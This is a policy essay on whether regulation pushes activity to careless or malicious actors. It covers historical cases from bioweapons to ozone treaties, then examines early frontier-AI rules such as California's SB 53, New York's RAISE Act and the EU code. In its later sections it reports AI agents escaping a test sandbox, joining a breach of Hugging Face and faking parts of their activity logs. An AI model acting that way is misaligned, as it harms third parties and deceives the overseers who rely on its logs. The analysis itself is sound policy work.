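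Inspections would probably have reduced the programme without ending it, judging by what happened when Soviet leaders began to expect them. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed germ weapons because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty seemed likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the production lines that filled the bombs. The military delayed, but between 1989 and 1991 it removed the filling machines and destroyed the stocks. Advanced research, which was easier to hide, continued.

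Visits had similar limits. When foreign experts first toured Soviet sites in 1991, their hosts lied to them about what they saw. Visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed Western suspicions, but they stopped after Russia demanded access to American military laboratories abroad and long lists of agreed definitions. Russia's main military institutes remain closed to outsiders. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification, partly because officials thought inspectors would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets. CISSM considers this a serious mistake, given that the Soviet Union had cheated successfully for 18 years. But the Soviet Union might never have signed a treaty with strict inspections.

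Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding an AI training run that fills a huge data centre, because it is closer in scale to a bomb-filling line than to a laboratory bench. Research on better algorithms needs far less equipment and would be about as hard to find as the work that continued in Soviet laboratories.

### The encryption that governments weakened

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of guesses needed to find it. For most of the Cold War, American law treated encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence for each customer. In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) estimates that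 a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month.

The limit was meant for foreigners, but it also weakened security at home. American computer companies typically made more than half of their sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could see from the difference that they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

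Anyone determined to have strong encryption could still get it. In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. PGP soon spread abroad. A grand jury investigated Zimmermann but never charged him. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the publication. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and the total had grown by 22 per cent in about 18 months.

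That survey is good evidence that strong encryption was available abroad, but weaker evidence that American rules had driven business there. Hoffman and colleagues counted products without measuring their sales, and their work was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. They also cite a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets. Their best example of business moving abroad is Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and took half of the European market. Brokat was a legitimate competitor, so its success hurt American companies without putting anyone in danger.

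American spies gained from the controls, as the government intended. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, accept that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. An intelligence agency that intercepts messages in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide which to keep, and even weak encryption can defeat that sorting if enough people use it. By delaying the general use of encryption, the controls kept most of the world's messages readable. The controls became untenable when online commerce needed security and programmers began to share their code freely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration said in September 1999 that it would allow keys of almost any length, and the new rules followed in January 2000.

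The weak ciphers remained in use after the law that had required them ended. Programmers had built "export-grade" modes into the software that secures websites, and many servers still supported them for compatibility with old programs. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which used one of these modes. An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as a shared wireless network, changes the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a short key, which the browser accepts because of a bug, even though it never requested one. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic between the browser and the server.

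Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of the secure servers that browsers trusted still accepted this kind of encryption. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break a key that the National Security Agency used for its public website. The agency had been the main advocate of weak export ciphers. Most servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who broke it could keep using it.

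The same year, researchers found a related attack, Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself, which did not include the chosen grade of encryption in the server's signed reply. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reported that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular web addresses were vulnerable. About 92 per cent of those relied on one of two prime numbers. After a week of calculation for each number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The original designers had chosen keys that only the National Security Agency was supposed to be able to break, but after two decades of better computers and mathematics, a university could break them too.

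Researchers discovered both attacks, and there is no public record of criminals using either on a large scale. Companies also fixed the problem quickly. Within a week of the FREAK announcement, the share of trusted servers that were vulnerable had fallen to 6.5 per cent. Malicious actors therefore gained years of opportunity but little proven profit. They had that opportunity because the rule had put a weakness into the product, and repealing the rule could not remove it. A law could leave a similarly lasting weakness in AI systems if it required developers to build in hidden access for officials, but not if it only required them to report test results.

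### When a rule on hacking tools reached the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. In 2013 its 41 members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. They were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents.

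The members tried to be careful. They controlled only the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, not the software itself. But they defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's protections and then extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Security researchers often write such software to prove that a flaw is real, so explaining the flaw to a manufacturer in another country could count as exporting the technology for developing intrusion software.

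Few people outside the security industry noticed until the US Department of Commerce proposed its own version in May 2015. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a "deluge" of objections, many warning that the rule would discourage research on software flaws worldwide. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts security companies' complaints that the rule also covered ordinary protective products, because these alter other programs to monitor them. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives the example of Metasploit, a widely used program for testing a network's defences, which could have needed an export licence. The department withdrew its proposal.

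Because of that withdrawal, American researchers never had to work under the 2013 wording and avoided most of the harm they had predicted, though some of it happened elsewhere. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a Japanese hacking contest, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws to manufacturers, because the company was not sure it could comply with Japan's version of the rules.

The controls did affect one of the companies they were aimed at. VUPEN, a French firm that sold ways of exploiting unknown software flaws, announced that it would supply only approved agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security. But in 2015 its founder started a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, which had not yet adopted the controls. That move is consistent with leakage, though nobody outside the company knows how far the rules influenced it.

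In December 2017 the members, now 42 with India, changed the text to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. A participant in the talks wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid disrupting the defence of the internet, and CyberScoop reported that researchers doing this work would no longer need a licence to share their tools abroad. The United States put its own rule into force in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that it restricts exports meant for malicious use, and exports to certain countries and governments, while broadly allowing legitimate security work. The rule is complicated enough that the Commerce Department published a long FAQ on it, BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022).

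Anyone can claim to be a defender, but an exemption based on purpose makes little difference to criminal groups, which do not apply for export licences anyway. Commercial spyware companies are the most likely to abuse it, but they have offices and bank accounts and can be prosecuted for lying. A bigger weakness is that a government can license a sale that others would condemn. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar controls, and its defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus, the spyware that several governments used against journalists.

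AI that finds software flaws raises the same difficulty. The hacking trait in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover a defender's model as well as an attacker's. The members took four years to change the wording they agreed in 2013, which suggests that drafters should consult defenders before agreeing on a text.

### What Europe's privacy law did to small companies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. It applies to any company that serves people in Europe, so a company cannot avoid it simply by moving abroad. Its effects on competition have been easier to measure than those of most technology laws.

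Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites. A typical site uses outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these suppliers collect personal data. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of that increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

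Part of this was the law's purpose, since fewer companies were collecting data about each visitor, and the leaders gained only a larger share of a smaller market. But the law also gave websites a reason to prefer large suppliers, because a site can be liable for what its suppliers do with its visitors' data, and trusting one large company with a legal department is easier than checking ten small ones.

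Both effects had faded by the end of 2018. Websites may have found good substitutes for the suppliers they dropped, or they may have stopped complying once they decided that regulators were unlikely to punish them. The second explanation fits the study's finding that the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

GDPR harmed apps more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so users also lose some that would have succeeded when half as many appear. Using a market model, the researchers estimated that the long-run benefit to users fell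 by about a third.

This estimate is less certain than the counts. The law affected developers all over the world, so it is hard to find similar apps that it didn't affect, and some of the change may have had other causes. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained. Losing an app that left because it could not protect its users' data may do little harm.

The GDPR is therefore fairly good evidence that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, at least at first. Neither study measured whether activity moved to malicious actors. But a rule with high fixed costs can strengthen a careless company simply because it is large, and the large companies that gained share under the GDPR were not especially careful. France fined Google 50 million euros under the new law in January 2019, and Ireland fined Facebook's owner, Meta, a record 1.2 billion in 2023.

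### Vapes that nobody authorised

Before selling a new tobacco product in the United States, its maker must show that allowing the sale is "appropriate for the protection of public health". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands of these products were already on sale, and eventually set September 2020 as the deadline for applications. Many people propose a similar requirement for advanced AI, under which a licence would depend on the developer's own evidence of safety.

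The agency received applications for about 27 million products, counting every flavour and strength separately, and rejected nearly all of them. By July 2025 it had authorised 39, all tobacco- or menthol-flavoured. They came from four companies, three of which belonged to large tobacco groups.

Most of the market ignored the decision. British American Tobacco estimated in its results for 2024 that illicit products made up about 70 per cent of American vaping sales. Altria, which owns the Marlboro brand in the United States, put flavoured disposable vapes, most of them unauthorised, at more than 60 per cent. Both companies sell authorised products and want the government to remove illegal competitors, so they have a reason to choose high figures. Exact numbers are hard to get because many vape shops and online sellers do not share their sales data, but there is little doubt that unauthorised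 products are widely available.

Importers of cheap disposable vapes, most of them made in China, gained most. These importers were careless rather than malicious. They took business from small American firms that had applied to the FDA, been refused and obeyed. The large tobacco companies also gained, because they could afford the studies the FDA demanded. The rule therefore helped both big established companies and sellers who broke the law, as critics predict.

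Gaps in the rule helped the importers. In early 2020 the agency said it would act first against flavoured cartridges, and sales of disposable devices grew quickly. In 2021 the popular brand Puff Bar switched to nicotine made in a laboratory, because the law covered only products derived from tobacco. Congress closed that gap in 2022, but by then the main problem was enforcement. The devices are small, shippers label them as toys or shoes, and thousands of shops sell them. In 2025 American officials announced that they had seized 4.7 million in a single operation, about one week's sales of all e-cigarettes at the shops in one national sales survey at the end of 2022.

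Even so, the rule may not have backfired. The break-even result depends on how many sales moved to illegal products because of the rule, which the large unauthorised share does not measure, and on how much more dangerous those products are. The government's annual survey also found that the number of school pupils using e-cigarettes fell from about 5.4 million in 2019 to 1.6 million in 2024, although Elf Bar, an unauthorised brand, was the most popular among pupils still vaping in 2024. A higher legal age for buying tobacco and pandemic school closures probably explain part of the fall.

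The e-cigarette market is a better guide to regulating open-weight models than to regulating frontier training. Like a disposable vape, a downloaded model is easy to copy and hide, so it will still spread widely if an agency refuses to authorise it, whereas building a frontier model takes equipment that cannot be smuggled across a border in a mislabelled box.

### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

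The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which factories used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It could easily have failed through leakage. If only some countries had stopped making CFCs, the others could have taken over the business and sold to everyone.

The drafters prevented this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. The restrictions then expanded to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore lost its foreign customers and most of its suppliers, and each new member made staying out more expensive. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these restrictions was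 central to the treaty's success. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the world has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

Other factors helped besides the trade limits. Rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and poorer countries also had more time to comply. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and DuPont, a large American producer, came to support controls that would create a market for them. DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, and in this case its interest served the public.

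In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States and Europe from countries that could still make them legally. A later and more serious breach involved CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam. All members were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from a few small exemptions. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, a rise of about 25 per cent, although governments were reporting almost no production.

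Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories, closed illegal producers and tightened its monitoring. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, returning roughly to their level before the cheating began.

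The careless factories gained for about five years at the expense of competitors who paid for legal chemicals, then lost that advantage within about a year of being found out. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol had no international inspectors who could have caught them. But CFC-11 escapes into the air, where scientists in other countries can measure it without anyone's permission. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect a few small foam makers, whereas the Soviet government was running the biological weapons programme it denied having.

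A treaty on AI could copy the trade limits more easily than the detection. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that stayed out, much as Miotti proposes. But training an AI model releases nothing that a foreign laboratory can sample, and satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply but not what its chips are calculating. The incentives also differ. A foam factory could replace CFC-11 with a slightly more expensive chemical, but a country that gave up the most powerful AI would have no comparable substitute unless narrower systems could do most of the same tasks.

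## Who complies with the first rules on frontier AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the illegal CFC-11, so the evidence on its first rules consists mostly of records, such as which companies signed a code, which published what they had promised to, and which have been sued by a prosecutor. These records can show whether a company obeyed a rule, but not yet whether obeying it made a disaster less likely. The oldest of the American laws has been in force for less than a year.

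### What California asks for

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with a model above its compute threshold and annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and publish a report on each new model. Every three months, they normally also send Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, a summary of any catastrophic risk they have found in their internal use of the models, according to the agency's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This covers unreleased models, which are often a company's most powerful.

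The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold.

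Detecting a violation is harder than punishing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection, which makes whistleblowers a weaker check than they might have been.

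*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror what the industry already does. High compliance with such a law would therefore be weak evidence that it had restrained anyone.

### Three alleged violations

OpenAI has faced more public accusations under SB 53 than any other company, most of them from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. The first came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived people or hid its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

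OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. It relied on indirect tests and its own staff's judgement. A court might well accept that, but it means the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether it applied to the model.

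The later accusations are simpler. In May, OpenAI published a new framework to meet the law's requirements, which promised to place each model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older framework, which doesn't cover loss of control, and gave Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied.

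This accusation is much stronger than the first because anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. But the missing tiers don't show that the models were more dangerous than OpenAI said, and publishing the tiers would not by itself have made the models safer.

OpenAI exposed itself to the charge by making a specific promise. If it had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had little to check. SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard. This gives a careful company a reason to promise less and has little effect on a careless one that promised nothing difficult. The law does require a company to publish its reasons when it materially changes its framework, so critics can at least see when it weakens its commitments.

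### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the term covers death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of this duty.

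The duty did not apply to this incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack and that some faked parts of their activity logs. But a state official testified at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

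A prosecutor could argue that this exclusion does not cover the faked logs, because the statute exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The prosecutor would still have to show that the logs revealed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 might have done better. It would have required companies to report some incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, and to undergo yearly outside audits. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. Instead, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's terms. They could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

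A duty to report also fails if the company does not know what has happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could alert the state first, but only if the victim could tell whose model had attacked it.

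### Older laws did more

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than frontier AI. He argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments, and that it used an unsecured environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

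California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson (2026) had asked OpenAI for a response when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* was published. No court has ruled on these allegations.

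The suit gives some support to relying on liability. A prosecutor used general laws against a danger that SB 53's incident rule had missed, and those laws did not need a definition of frontier AI. But he acted after the attack, and he could do so because Hugging Face had survived it and could describe what happened.

### New York follows, with a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November.

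New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. However, the law's definitions, as described in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), are close to California's, so New York would probably not have heard of the Hugging Face attack any sooner. The state's new AI oversight office still has a lot of hiring to do. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's attorney general has since announced a separate unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

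Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Congress could override all three laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it at the time. A company that doubts these laws will last has less reason to build a large compliance department.

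### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows companies one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About two dozen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

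Meta refused the code but must still comply with the Act, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies, and may get more questions. Outsiders can therefore learn little about how careful a company is from whether it signed. Six months after xAI signed the safety chapter, its chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent, and the Commission opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

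| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |
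| Whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported | No, according to state officials | Probably not, had the law been in force | Possibly, since the code mentions cyberattacks involving a model |

The European fines are the only ones in the table that could seriously hurt a large company. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million. But by early December 2026, the Commission had had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and its enforcement is slow. It opened its first case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. It is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine has made a careless developer more careful.

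### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can withdraw their promises much more easily than governments can repeal a law. Anthropic withdrew its implied commitment to pause in February 2026. In its new safety policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

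Anthropic, a careful actor, is applying the warning about bad actors to its own case. In the displacement model, the warning holds if nearly all of Anthropic's customers would move to rivals that take more risk, which is plausible because switching is so easy. But a pause by Anthropic might also lead its rivals to hurry less, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team cuts fewer corners once its opponent slows down. The argument also suits a company that would file to sell shares to the public later that year, though that doesn't make it wrong.

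KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain limits. This is fairly strong evidence that companies facing competition do not keep voluntary promises to pause for long. It is weaker evidence about promises that are easier to keep, such as publishing test results.

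In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also pointed to the dropped commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The complaint about racing is still serious, because if self-improving AI is as dangerous as Anthropic warns, being more careful than its rivals may not be enough.

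### Six companies and an accord

Meta refused the European code but joined the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

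The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This matters little if the standards turn out to be demanding, because an auditor can start with interviews and documents, but it matters more if the companies help write the standards and choose auditors who won't embarrass them. Journalists will be able to see in January which companies have hired an auditor, but may not be able to see what the auditor finds.

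California's SB 53 does not require outside audits, so the accord will go further on this point if the companies keep their word. But a company that breaks the accord mainly risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That may be enough to deter a company that sells to the government, though it does not constrain developers that never joined.

### When caution looks like a cartel

After Amodei and other chief executives backed a slowdown in September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the executives' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and customers who prove such an agreement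 harmed them can recover three times their losses.

The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives expressing the same opinion in public is usually not enough. If the companies did make an agreement, good intentions might not protect them from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition.

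Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use the meetings to keep prices high, and so profit from an exemption meant for safety.

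Antitrust law may discourage the restraint that would make an AI race less dangerous, because companies that agree to slow down risk being sued, while those that never propose it avoid that risk. Guidance could reduce the risk by separating topics that restrict output, such as postponing a model, from those that don't, such as how to secure a sandbox. A statute ordering every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. It is also generally lawful for rivals to ask Congress together for such a statute.

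### Companies that tell, and companies that don't

In July 2026, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. Meta has since reported an incident. Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers have reported none, but they may have had no escapes, failed to notice them or decided not to disclose them.

The public record can make the more open companies look the most dangerous. OpenAI's disclosures led to hearings and an investigation, and Anthropic's critics relied partly on a policy it had published. A rival might conclude that keeping quiet is safer. OpenAI is an imperfect example of openness, though, because Bonta is suing it partly for withholding information.

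The state laws partly correct for this. Both make reporting compulsory, so a company that reports doesn't expose itself to criticism that its rivals avoid. Both also exempt the reports from public-records requests. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California's emergency agency will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. This confidentiality makes it less risky for companies to be candid, but it also prevents customers from learning which companies have the most accidents.

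The correction is small because so few incidents must be reported. If developers have to report only when a model injures someone or comes close to causing a catastrophe, officials will hear almost nothing about the smaller failures they could learn from. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant committee in California's Assembly, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It also argues that California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

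California could widen the reporting duty to cover any unauthorised access to an outside computer, including during a test. It could also give companies the kind of protection that American pilots get for reporting mistakes, which SB 53's penalty section does not offer. These changes would bring in reports from careful companies and from careless ones that fear being caught, but not from a company that does not know what its agents are doing.

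### Models that anyone can download

None of these rules reaches far beyond the companies that train the models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A safeguard on a hosted frontier model may therefore delay a malicious actor by a few months, until someone releases a comparable model that the actor can run privately. That delay is useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws the actor would exploit. If frontier models are improving twice as fast as before, a three-month gap now means about twice the difference in ability.

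SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind developers, so a person who merely downloads a model has no duties under either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model may take on a developer's duties, but normally only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Ordinary criminal law still applies to whatever the person does with the model.

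The first rules cover Chinese developers only partly. A Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe has the same legal duties as an American company, wherever it trained the model, but none was on the Commission's first list of signatories. The American state laws could cover a Chinese company in principle, but their compute threshold is 30 times what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Wiener, who wrote California's law, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" for open models, many of them developed abroad.

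### China's own rules

China had binding national rules on chatbots before the United States or the EU did, though American opponents of regulation often assume that it will not regulate AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make sure it produces no illegal content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities, and 302 had registered by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

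For the tests, a 2024 technical document directs developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and to check that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. No American federal law requires a comparable test before a chatbot's release.

These rules mostly address dangers other than those that worry Bengio or Miotti. Many of the forbidden answers concern politics, and the authorities require content to reflect "core socialist values". The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company researches or develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered an attack by an unreleased model during internal testing. SB 53 at least requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

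China has begun to address the larger risks through non-binding measures. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but imposes no penalties. It is even harder than in the United States to check how far the companies have kept their commitments, because China has fewer independent watchdogs and journalists to compare what companies promised with what they released.

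China therefore does regulate AI, contrary to the claim that rivals will not, but its present rules probably would not stop a Chinese company from racing to build more powerful models. The rules in California and New York probably would not stop a company from doing so either. Forlini and Nolan report that in September Altman asked for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. Such a treaty would have to restrict the pace of development, which neither country's laws now limit.
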